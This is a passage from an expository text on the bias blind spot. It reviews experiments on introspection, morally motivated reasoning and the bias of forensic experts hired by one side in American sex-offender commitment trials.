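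Only 19 of the 79 people who had rated themselves above average said that such measures would rate them less favourably. Fifty said that their ratings were accurate, and ten said they had been too modest, even though the description had made the bias easy to admit by presenting it as normal.

The researchers assumed that at most half of the 91 students, or 46, could be better than average, which would mean that at least 14 of the 60 who defended their ratings were wrong. But more than half of a group can be better than its mean, and the students were comparing themselves with the whole university, not only with each other. The students' average ratings, about 1.4 points better than the midpoint on both good and bad qualities, are stronger evidence of error, unless the study attracted unusually nice people. Even so, many of the students who defended their ratings may have been right.

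Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this study too. Only 21 per cent of the Hong Kong students and 18 per cent of the Americans said they had rated themselves too favourably. These figures are close to the original 24 per cent but not quite comparable, because they include people who had not rated themselves above average and so may have had nothing to admit.

The error is easier to establish in another experiment by Pronin and colleagues. Pairs of students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, matching photographs of strangers with the strangers' descriptions of themselves. The experimenter then gave each pair invented scores, 14 out of 18 for one student, chosen at random, and 6 for the other. Both students rated how valid the test was. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid. In those pairs, the high scorers' ratings averaged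 4.5 out of 7 and the low scorers' averaged 2.1.

The students then read that people tend to think well of tests they do well on. They saw both scores and both ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. Across the 15 pairs, they rated the influence at 3.57 out of 7 for themselves and 4.30 for their partners. Every student was also somebody's partner, so both figures describe the same 30 people and should have been equal.

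Most of the gap came from the students with high scores, who rated the score's influence at 3.67 for their own opinions of the test and 5.00 for those of their unsuccessful partners. They had some reason to rate their partners higher, because the unsuccessful students' opinions were further from the middle of the scale. The unsuccessful students rated themselves and their partners about equally. When the question asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead of the score's influence, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

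### Biased in general, but not this time

Most people will admit to being biased sometimes. In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) suspected that people would be less willing to admit it about a judgement they had just made. They asked some Cornell students to predict how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience things such as owning a home, getting lung cancer or living past 80. These students then rated how far wishful thinking had affected their predictions. A second group made no predictions and rated how far wishful thinking would affect them if they did. A third group rated its effect on another student's actual predictions, and a fourth rated its effect on predictions the average student might make.

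The 99 students saw the least wishful thinking in predictions they had just made, more in predictions they might make, and the most in those of the average student. The researchers repeated the comparison with 127 students, using ratings of a person's intelligence, ethics, realism and likeability instead of predictions, and got a similar result.

A person can admit to a general bias and still trust a particular judgement without contradiction. If wishful thinking spoils one in five of their predictions, any given prediction is still probably sound. But the researchers asked about the degree of bias, and they randomly assigned people either to make predictions or only to imagine making them. If both groups had judged themselves accurately, their average answers should have been about the same. The difference doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, but wishful thinking is common enough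 in predictions like these that the group admitting more bias was probably more accurate.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also compared each set of predictions with what other students expected a typical person to say. The further somebody else's predictions strayed from this, the more biased students thought those predictions were (a correlation of 0.45), but for their own predictions the correlation was practically zero. The researchers think students applied this sensible test only to other people because people look for their own bias in their own thoughts (the introspection illusion). *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) tests this explanation against competing ones.

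### Measuring the blind spot in one person

To find out whether some people have a larger blind spot than others, Scopelliti and colleagues wrote a questionnaire on 14 biases. People rate themselves and the average American on each one, from 1 to 7, and the score is

blind spot = average of (rating of the average American − rating of oneself)

The score measures only the difference between a person's rating of the average American and their rating of themselves. Someone who gives ratings of 6 and 4 on every item scores 2, and so does someone who gives ratings of 3 and 1, although the second person claims to be much less biased.

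Among 661 Americans, the average score was 1.48. 85 per cent of them gave ratings consistent enough across the 14 items to count as a blind spot by a fairly lenient statistical test, and only one person showed a clear tendency the other way. Scores were also quite stable. When 83 people from an earlier sample answered again eight days later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80.

In that earlier sample, people rated themselves as less biased than others by the widest margin, 2.1 points, for doing or believing something because many other people do. The margin was narrowest, at 0.8 points, for being more sceptical of evidence that an activity is dangerous if one does it oneself, the bias Kunda found in women who drank a lot of coffee.

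Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that a 2012 study by West, Meserve and Stanovich found no link with cognitive ability. Scopelliti and colleagues got mixed and mostly weak results. People who did better on trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball had somewhat smaller blind spots (a correlation of −0.23), and people with higher maths scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, had very slightly smaller ones. Verbal scores made no clear difference, and people who enjoy thinking hard had slightly larger blind spots.

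A hundred of the participants also took six tests of decision-making, which measured, for example, whether they could ignore money they had already spent and whether they knew the limits of their own knowledge. None was reliably related to the blind spot, and the average correlation was 0.08. With so few people, a modest link could have gone undetected, but there is no sign that people who think they are less biased than others are generally right, or that they are especially bad at making decisions. Scopelliti and colleagues also cite work by West and Stanovich that found little or no relation between people's claims about particular biases and how they did on tests of those biases.

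The blind spot is also more than a high opinion of oneself. When 156 people compared their abilities with other people's, those with larger blind spots rated themselves higher at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, but lower at hard things, such as juggling. People who simply thought they were better than others would not rate themselves lower at hard things. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that people with larger blind spots focus on their own performance and forget that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle. The effects were small, however, and people with larger blind spots also had slightly higher self-esteem.

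If people think that others are more biased than they are, they may listen to them less. In a test of this, 178 people estimated the weight of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate they saw a guess that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answer. The researchers calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

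People with larger blind spots gave advice less weight. A person who first says 10 pounds, sees a guess of 20 and changes to 14 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. In the analysis with the larger estimate, each extra point on the blind-spot scale went with a weight about 0.05 lower, so someone with a score two points higher would have ended up at 13 pounds instead of 14.

Most participants would probably have done better to rely more on the advice, since it was the average of two people's guesses and averaging tends to cancel out individual errors. Ignoring advice can still be right when a good judge of weight gets it from a bad one. In a further study, people with larger blind spots also gained less from training meant to reduce a different bias.

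### Seeing things as they are

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces part of the bias blind spot to naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. A naive realist expects other reasonable people with the same information to reach the same conclusions, and so attributes disagreement to something about the other person, such as self-interest or having been misled. Because people often meet others who disagree with them but never disagree with their own current judgments, they see many apparent cases of bias in others and very few in themselves.

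Opinion polls after the disputed American presidential election of 2000 may illustrate this. The Supreme Court's ruling on the Florida recount favoured George W. Bush. Ehrlinger and colleagues report that 94 per cent of his supporters thought the ruling was fair, compared with 17 per cent of Al Gore's. Two thirds of Gore's supporters thought the justices' personal political views had influenced them, compared with 31 per cent of Bush's.

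Simple vanity would lead people to think themselves less biased than everybody else, but naive realism predicts that they will think people who agree with them are unbiased too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers asked people which of five American policies towards Afghanistan they favoured, from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. Some participants then rated how much good reasons (such as logic and knowledge of the region) and bad ones (such as wishful thinking and ideological rigidity) had influenced their own view. Others did the same for people who shared their view. Both groups reported a lot of influence from good reasons and little from bad ones. Both saw more bias behind the next most acceptable policy, and much more behind the policy they liked least.

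A wish to think well of one's own side could have the same effect. Either explanation fits the Stanford students' ratings of their parents, whom they considered about as biased as themselves and less biased than the average American.

In another study, Stanford students read an anonymous student's opinions on ten subjects, including abortion and capital punishment. The more they disagreed with the other student, the less they thought that good reasons, rather than biases, had shaped that student's opinions. This was mostly because they saw less influence from good reasons (a correlation of −0.58 with disagreement), and only slightly because they saw more from bias (0.18). Disagreement seems to make people doubt that others have good grounds for their opinions more than it makes them suspect bias, which only partly fits naive realism.

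Seeing more bias in people who disagree need not be a mistake. If someone has good grounds for an opinion, those who reject it have probably made an error, and bias is a common cause of error. The supporter of the policy in the earlier worked example used the same reasoning to doubt an unwelcome study, without any motive. Survey answers that look like naive realism may therefore be reasonable inferences from well-founded opinions. The surveys did not measure how well founded the opinions were.

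Ehrlinger and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking groups on opposite sides of an issue to rate each other. At campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, they asked 68 students whether a personal connection to the region gives someone insight or makes them biased. Jewish students thought an Arab or Muslim background was more biasing than Arab and Muslim students did, and Arab and Muslim students thought a Jewish background was more biasing than Jewish students did. Arab and Muslim students thought their own connection gave them insight, while Jewish students did not think theirs led particularly to either insight or bias.

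The researchers found the same pattern when they asked white and minority students about affirmative action in university admissions, and even when they asked athletes about a weight room. Only varsity athletes, who represent the university, could use the room, and the question was whether to open it to intramural athletes. Participants marked a 16-centimetre line to show whether being a varsity or intramural athlete would help or hinder a student on a committee in seeing the issue clearly. Varsity athletes rated being a varsity athlete 2.4 centimetres towards helping and being an intramural athlete 4.2 centimetres towards hindering. Intramural athletes rated being an intramural athlete 0.9 centimetres towards helping and being a varsity athlete 2.1 centimetres towards hindering.

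The two groups cannot both be right about who sees the issue more clearly. But each may be right that its own experience is useful, because an athlete who uses the weight room every day learns how crowded it gets and also gains a reason to keep other people out.

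## What people find when they look inward for bias

Suppose one of the varsity athletes wanted to check whether self-interest had influenced their opinion about the weight room. They might think back, find no wish to keep other people out, and conclude that it had not. This check works only if people can tell what caused their own judgements, which many psychologists have doubted since the 1970s.

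### Giving the reasons anyone would guess

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them, and added several of their own. In one, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

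In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold and intolerant. Most students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their opinion of his accent, and said that the accent had made them dislike him.

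In a third experiment, on word association, the researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

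Nisbett and Wilson mostly tested influences that posed little threat to people's pride, such as a word list or the position of some stockings, so vanity is unlikely to explain the mistakes. If people can miss an influence they have no reason to deny, they can presumably miss self-interest too, without trying to deceive themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people mostly explain their own behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. To test this, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. The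 other students read the description afterwards and predicted almost exactly the same effect, so having read the full scene had not helped students see that the description made no difference.

On this theory, people can still be right about themselves. Someone who blames a bad mood on a lost wallet is probably right, but a stranger who knew about the wallet would have said the same.

### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

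Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that people can be badly wrong about themselves, but not how often. The two researchers added that their own predictions about what would influence people had been no more accurate than the participants' reports.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review of earlier research as selective, and argues that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect. For example, asking students how a description affected them could suggest that it did. The paper also objects to treating agreement between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack insight. Someone who puts on a coat because it is cold will give the same explanation as an observer, but that doesn't mean the wearer is guessing.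 This objection is weaker against the experiment with the novel, where both groups made the same mistake. Other critics reanalysed a related experiment and found clear evidence that people had some insight into their own judgements.

To know whether the description of the crib made the scene more moving, participants would have needed to know how moving the scene was without it, which they could not have observed even with a perfect view of their own thoughts. Similarly, people cannot tell by looking inward whether a motive swayed them, because they cannot see what they would have concluded if their interests had been different.

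More recent research suggests that people know more about their biases than Nisbett and Wilson believed. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues gave 727 people tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, then asked whether and how each had influenced them. Participants' answers correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many were almost perfectly aware of it. Correlations of that size still mean that many people were mistaken. Some of the biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate, involve no embarrassing motive, so people may be less perceptive about selfishness or envy.

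### Thoughts for oneself, behaviour for others

People who cannot see what influenced them could still judge themselves by their behavior, as they judge others. If somebody does badly on a test and then calls the test unfair, other people will suspect bias. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) investigated why that person is less likely to suspect it.

Pronin describes an experiment on this in *The Introspection Illusion*, a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (Zanna, 2009). Researchers used the same supposed test of social intelligence as the earlier research on the blind spot, but this time told everyone that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud into a tape recorder about the test's validity, then rated its validity and judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw each test-taker's score and rating, and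 half of the observers also heard the recording.

The test-takers considered themselves less biased than observers considered them. Observers judged by behaviour, and the more harshly a test-taker rated the test, the more biased observers thought that person was (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation between test-takers' ratings of the test and their views of their own bias was only 0.17, which could have been chance. Only 3 of the 27 recordings included any sign that the speaker was aware they might be biased.

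Hearing the recordings didn't change how much bias observers saw, although most of them thought the recordings were genuine. They apparently accepted that a person had no biased thoughts but still thought the person was biased.

In a similar experiment, people compared their own qualities with the average person's. The further above average they rated themselves, the more biased observers thought they were. Their judgments of their own bias did not follow this pattern, and only one of 32 showed any awareness that they might be biased.

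These samples were small. With 27 test-takers, the true correlation could be about as high as it was for the observers, so the experiment does not show that people completely ignore their own behaviour. The observers may also have been wrong about individuals. Test-takers with low scores had a motive to criticise the test, but they also had good grounds to do so, because the researchers had made up the scores.

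Pronin and Kugler found that people define bias differently for themselves and for others. They asked students whether being biased, after a roulette wheel has landed on red four times in a row, might mean thinking that black must be due next or placing an unusually large bet on black. Sixty-eight per cent chose the thought when the question was about themselves, compared with 42 per cent when it was about somebody called Linda.

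### Treating a feeling as a sign of bias

If people judge their own bias by looking inward, changing the thoughts and feelings they find should change their judgement. Pronin's chapter describes an experiment that tested this at a selective American university. Students read that the university might deduct 20 per cent from the scores of applicants from the north-eastern United States because it had too many students from that region. The proposal irritated students from the north-east, and the researchers expected them to take their irritation as a sign of bias.

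All the students read about the proposal on purple paper. The experimenter told some of them that the colour had been annoying people and might put them in a bad mood. North-eastern students who heard this gave themselves lower ratings for bias than those who didn't, presumably because they blamed the paper for their irritation. The remark had no such effect on students from elsewhere. The difference was only just statistically significant, but the experiment is better evidence than a survey because the researchers changed how people interpreted a feeling and then saw their ratings of their own bias change.

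The experiment also suggests that people can find signs of bias even when bias has had little effect. About 91 per cent of students opposed the proposal, and those from the north-east were no more likely to oppose it than the rest. Their irritation may have made them suspect a bias that had not changed their opinion, and a remark about purple paper was enough to remove the suspicion.

Conscious thoughts seem to matter in the same way. In another study, Californian students voted on proposals, such as raising the maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles, that researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. They wrote down their thoughts about each proposal before voting. Party labels strongly influenced the votes, but students generally judged the labels' effect on them to be smaller than observers did. Those whose notes mentioned their party's position were more likely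 to admit its influence.

### Learning that introspection is unreliable

If the blind spot comes from trusting introspection too much, people should lose it when they learn how unreliable introspection can be. Pronin and Kugler gave some students an article called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", supposedly from the journal *Science*, which described classic experiments where unconscious cues affected people's behaviour without their noticing. Other students read an unrelated article. Both groups then compared their own susceptibility to various biases with their classmates', in what they thought was a separate study.

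Students who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot, rating themselves as less biased than their classmates, while those who had read about unconscious influences did not.

The article may have changed only what students said about themselves. Pronin's chapter reports how students rated themselves, and a student can claim to be average but still make the same biased judgements. Some students might also have guessed that admitting to bias was the well-informed answer, although presenting the ratings as a separate study should have made this less likely. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, lists as an open question whether people who learn about the limits of introspection also try to correct their biases.

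The social intelligence test could help show whether the article reduces bias or only makes people more modest. Researchers could have half the students read the article, then randomly give all of them high or low scores. If the article reduced bias, high and low scorers who had read it would disagree less about the test's validity than those who had not. If it only made them more modest, they would disagree just as much but admit that they might be biased. The mock lawsuit gives some reason to expect the second result, since telling disputants about self-serving bias did not reduce it. But that warning did not explain that people can be biased without noticing, which Pronin thinks is necessary for a warning to work.

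### Three explanations for the blind spot

People may rate themselves as less biased than others for reasons other than introspection. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, David Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations in two online experiments with 1,057 Americans and Canadians. They found this blind spot for every bias they asked about.

One possibility is that people who claim to be less biased than others are right. If so, people with large blind spots should do better on tests of the biases themselves. In the second experiment, participants took such tests for six biases. Those with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20), but with one exception, people with larger blind spots were no less biased on the tests. Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected this explanation. (They also report that the 2012 study by West, Meserve and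 Stanovich found larger blind spots among more able people, whereas Chandrashekar and colleagues describe it as finding no link.)

To test the introspection account, Mandel and colleagues asked participants how far, when making their ratings, they had tried to "get inside" their own head, or the average respondent's, and how far they had considered the way people generally behave. Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection for themselves and more on general behaviour for others. Mandel and colleagues found that people relied more on general behaviour for both themselves and others, as these average answers on a seven-point scale show.

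| | Getting inside the person's head | How people generally behave |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself | 4.38 | 4.67 |
| Rating the average respondent | 4.35 | 4.80 |

The preference for general behaviour was slightly weaker when people rated themselves, which fits the introspection account. But people who used more different methods to judge themselves and others had only slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.11, so the difference in method accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in blind spots. The link was no longer detectable after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

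The third explanation concerns the wording of the surveys, which usually introduce each bias as something psychologists say people show. Participants have just read that people in general are biased, so they can reasonably say that the average respondent is, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. The gap between the two ratings could then come from the ordinary assumption in conversation that what one has just heard is true and relevant.

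Mandel and colleagues predicted that if this were true, participants would agree more closely about the average respondent than about themselves, and would more often rate the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale. Both predictions were correct. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated the average respondent's bias above the midpoint, and 50 per cent rated their own above it. In the second, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. The researchers concluded that the conversational explanation had the most support.

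This support is weak, however, because the other explanations lead to much the same predictions. Ratings of the average respondent should vary less than self-ratings anyway, because all participants are rating the same average respondent, while each self-rating describes a different person. And if people think others are more biased for any reason, they will put others above the midpoint more often. A stronger test would be to change the wording, for instance by leaving out the claim that people show the bias, and see whether the gap shrinks.

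The conversational explanation also does not easily account for the observers' judgments in Pronin and Kugler's experiment. Each observer judged a particular stranger, and they saw more bias in strangers who had rated the test more harshly. Observers making a general statement about people would have had no reason to distinguish between test-takers.

The 2022 results make it less likely that introspection is the main reason for the gap in survey ratings. But the researchers asked people to remember how they had made a judgement, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people did badly. Pronin and Kugler's evidence about how people made their ratings has the same weakness. The purple paper experiment avoids this problem because it did not rely on people's own accounts of their method.

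Even if question wording fully explained the blind spot in surveys, introspection could still be a poor way to find bias. Someone can rate themselves as just as biased as other people and still miss a particular motive when they look for it.

### What a clean search is worth

A search for bias is informative only if biased and unbiased people get different results. Suppose that 90 per cent of biased people and 95 per cent of unbiased people find no sign of bias when they look inward. The other 5 per cent of unbiased people notice something like the north-eastern students' irritation and wrongly suspect themselves. Suppose also that, given a person's interests, there is a 60 per cent chance that they are biased on some question.

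Out of 1,000 people in this position, 600 are biased, and 540 of them find nothing. The other 400 are unbiased, and 380 of them find nothing. So 920 people find nothing, and the proportion of them who are biased is

540 / 920 = 59 per cent

A person who looks carefully for bias in themselves and finds none should lower their estimate of the chance that they are biased from 60 per cent to about 59. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which is close to 1, the ratio at which the search would provide no evidence.

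These figures are only illustrative, but it is plausible that 90 per cent of biased people would find nothing. In Pronin and Kugler's recordings, 24 of 27 test-takers showed no awareness of possible bias, though some of them may not have been biased, and thinking aloud about a test is not the same as searching for a motive. The search would be more informative for biases that people notice more easily. If only half of biased people found nothing, then finding nothing would lower the chance of bias from 60 to 44 per cent.

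Finding a sign of bias is more informative than finding none. In the original example, only 80 people in 1,000 find a sign, but 60 of them are biased, so anyone who does should raise their estimate of the chance that they are biased to 75 per cent.

Looking inward again for bias does not help much. If ten searches were independent, finding nothing in all ten would lower the chance of bias to about 47 per cent. But somebody who goes over the same decision ten times is using the same memories, and whatever hid the motive the first time will probably hide it again. A long search may mainly make the person feel more certain than they should.

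### Bias that people recognise and approve of

Under some conditions, people notice that something other than the evidence has influenced them. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) ran four preregistered studies of beliefs that people considered morally good or bad to hold. They counted a belief as biased if it depended on considerations unrelated to its accuracy, but did not assume that such bias is always wrong.

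In the first study, which had two versions with 347 participants in total, people considered claims such as "God exists", "people have free will" and "black holes exist". They said whether they believed each claim, how strong their evidence was, and whether believing it would make them a better or more helpful person. When people thought their evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it only 17 per cent of the time. That rose to 43 per cent for the fifth of claims with the greatest moral value, and people generally felt justified in believing them. Beliefs that would only make life easier or make the person more popular did not show this pattern.

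The second study tested whether people could recognise a moral influence on a judgement they had just made. Cusimano and Lombrozo found two similar 1990s studies of restaurant tipping in Houston. One reported that ethnic minorities left smaller tips than white customers, and the other found no difference. They randomly assigned 1,070 people to read about one of them. Some learned only its methods and aims, while others also learned its results.

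People who knew only the methods and aims of the study that found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.84 out of 7. Those who also knew the result rated it at 3.49. For the other study, knowing the result made no difference. Prior belief does not easily explain the lower rating, because people in a pilot study had tended to guess that Black customers tipped less, so the result was probably less surprising to participants but more uncomfortable.

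Cusimano and Lombrozo then asked participants how much their views on whether it is disrespectful to judge people by race had influenced their assessment of the study. Those who had read about the racial difference put the influence at 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 among those who had read only the study's methods and aims, and 3.40 among those who had read that there was no difference. Answers to a similar question about judging people by sex, which was irrelevant to either result, showed no such increase. Most participants (74 per cent) thought their moral views had influenced them by the right amount.

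In the third study, 700 people read about the results of one of the tipping studies and said whether they believed them. Seventy per cent accepted the finding of no racial difference, but only 53 per cent accepted the finding of a racial difference. Participants then rated how much concerns about respect had affected their own belief and other participants' beliefs.

Most groups showed the usual blind spot. Those who accepted the racial difference, for example, rated the influence on themselves at 3.60 and on others at 4.70. But the roughly 155 people who read about the difference and did not accept it rated both at about 4.5 to 4.6. They were the most likely to have resisted the evidence for moral reasons, and they thought they were as biased as everyone else. A further study with 500 people found the same pattern. Across the whole sample, people still thought wishful thinking affected others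 more than themselves.

The fourth study dealt with puberty-suppressing drugs for teenagers with gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between one's body and one's gender identity). Some of the 800 participants read that the psychological functioning of Dutch teenagers had improved after about two years on the drugs. Others read that the same teenagers' gender dysphoria had not improved. Participants had already said how worried they were about giving treatment to a teenager who would later regret it, and about denying it to one who needed it.

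People who worried more about regret were less likely to accept the evidence of improvement and more likely to accept the evidence of no change, even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier opinions. Those who worried more about denying treatment showed the opposite pattern. When participants explained what had influenced them, they tended to mention the worry that fitted their conclusion. About three quarters said they had given each worry the right amount of weight.

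This is hard to reconcile with Kunda's view that people adopt a belief only if they can maintain an illusion of objectivity. It also means pointing out a bias may not settle a disagreement, since each side may already know about its moral concerns and think they deserve weight. Cusimano and Lombrozo note that philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to demand more evidence for a belief that could do more harm.

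The studies show that people can be right about a moral influence, but the participants may not have discovered it by looking inward. In the second study, the researchers reminded each person how disrespectful they thought it was to judge people by race, then asked whether this had influenced them. Someone who remembered being sceptical of the finding could work out that it probably had, just as an outsider could. Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows for accurate answers of this kind, because a moral objection is a plausible reason to doubt a finding.

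### Which motives people are likely to miss

People seem most likely to recognise a motive when it comes to mind as a reason they are willing to give. Someone who thinks a conclusion is disrespectful can say so, and may be proud that this influenced their judgement. People may also notice a motive that comes with a strong feeling, such as irritation, though they can easily mistake the feeling's source. They are more likely to miss a wish that only affects which memories come to mind or when they stop looking for evidence, especially if the wish would be embarrassing to admit.

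A good motive can also make a less flattering one harder to find. A manager who turns down a potential rival may be sincerely worried about how the applicant would get on with the team. When looking for bias, the manager could find this worry, admit that it influenced the decision, and feel that the search was honest. Rivalry could have influenced the decision too, but having found one motive, the manager has less reason to look for another.

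Pronin explains that people who have consciously tried to be objective may find false signs of objectivity when they look inward. They remember making a real effort and take it as evidence that they succeeded. Professionals whose job is to be impartial may be especially prone to this mistake because they make that effort every day.

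## Forensic experts hired by one side

Psychologists and psychiatrists who testify in court have a professional duty to be impartial, but the prosecution or the defence often chooses and pays them. When an expert's opinion drifts towards the side that hired them, researchers call it adversarial allegiance. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini have studied it mainly in American trials that decide whether a sex offender who has finished a prison sentence should stay confined as a danger to the public. In 2013 Texas was one of 20 states with a law allowing this confinement, according to *Psychology Study Questions Merit Of Expert Testimony In Trials* (Morgan, 2013). Experts on opposite sides of these trials often score the same offender on the same tests, so researchers can compare their scores directly.

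### Two ways of scoring an offender

One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has a maximum score of 40. Experts rate an offender on traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The other, the Static-99R, has a maximum of 12 and mostly uses facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Two experts reading the same file should count the same number of convictions, but they can easily disagree about how charming the offender is.

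In research settings, two experts scoring the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Experts in court agree much less. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes trials in which prosecution experts gave offenders an average of about 24 points and defence experts gave the same offenders about 18. Agreement between opposing experts was 0.39 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 or more in research. A six-point difference can determine whether an offender reaches 30, the conventional threshold for calling somebody a psychopath.

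Some of the disagreement between experts is unrelated to which side hired them. In a study of 558 Texas offenders, about a third of the variation in PCL-R totals came from differences between the evaluators, some of whom gave higher scores than others. But those differences alone would not explain why the prosecution's experts gave the higher scores.

### Choosing experts or changing them

Lawyers could produce such a gap through their choice of experts, without any expert changing their mind. A prosecutor can hire a psychologist known to give high scores, and a defence lawyer can look for a more lenient one. Experts can also choose which side to work for.

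Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in a capital case. Most (140) said they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The eighteen averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for anyone. So experts' opinions do affect which side some of them will work for.

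Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues randomly assigned experts to sides to test whether experts also shift toward a side once it has hired them. Because neither lawyers nor experts could choose whom they worked with, any difference between the groups beyond chance had to arise after the assignment, as in the mock lawsuit.

The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in the two tests if they agreed to do some paid scoring afterwards. Of those trained, 108 came back to score up to four files for $400. Each first spent about 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. He told the prosecution group that the offenders who were brought to trial were more likely than other sex offenders to reoffend, and told the defence group that not every sex offender posed a high risk. He also hinted at future work.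 All the experts received the same files, which came from real cases. Only four guessed that the job was not genuine.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reported that experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. On the PCL-R, the gap was about three points for three of the four files. The fourth file described an offender with very few psychopathic traits, which left less room for the scores to differ. The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction, but the difference was statistically significant for only one file.

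The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If each side's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, an average prosecution expert would score that offender higher than about 80 per cent of defence experts would. A court that heard one randomly chosen expert from each side would get the higher score from the prosecution's expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if the sides did not differ.

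The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of these pairings. The test's normal error should produce such a gap less than 3 per cent of the time. The hiring side does not explain all of the difference between these rates, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34. If we again assume bell curves, a three-point average gap and the 29 per cent figure imply that the prosecution expert would have scored more than six points higher in about 13 per cent of pairings even if the side had made no difference. On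 this rough estimate, working for a side about doubled the number of such disagreements.

The cause of the drift is less clear. The experiment did not separate the effects of belonging to a side, hoping for more work and hearing the lawyer's opinion. The lawyer's remarks may have influenced even experts who did not care who won. Someone who believed that prosecutors bring only the most dangerous offenders to trial might read an ambiguous passage in a file more severely. That would be a scoring mistake, since the tests are supposed to measure what is in the file.

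Murrie and colleagues thought the pull toward the side that hired them would be stronger in real cases, because experts may deal with a lawyer for weeks and can choose whom to interview and which records to request. The gap in the Texas trials was about twice as large. But that gap also includes any effect of lawyers choosing their experts, so a stronger pull may not account for all of the extra three points.

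A more factual test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because experts also have to explain what a score means. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a Static-99R score that made the risk look as low as possible. Nobody had assigned these evaluators to a side, so the survey can't show whether they developed this preference through working for the defence or already had it. But it shows that two experts can agree on a score and still give a court different impressions of the offender.

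### Experts on their own bias

After the experiment, the researchers told the experts the truth and sent them their scores. In two follow-up surveys, all the experts agreed that adversarial allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. In their report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced on Grantome, the researchers add that experts tended to suspect the colleagues least like themselves, with public-sector experts suspecting private practitioners and older experts suspecting younger ones. But neither experience, specialty nor attitudes to sex offenders explained the differences in scores.

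Some of the experts who denied being biased may have been right, since Murrie said that not every expert had shown bias. But even the researchers could not tell which experts were unbiased, because each worked for only one side. The effect did not come from a few extreme scorers, and the researchers looked for characteristics that would identify the biased experts but found none.

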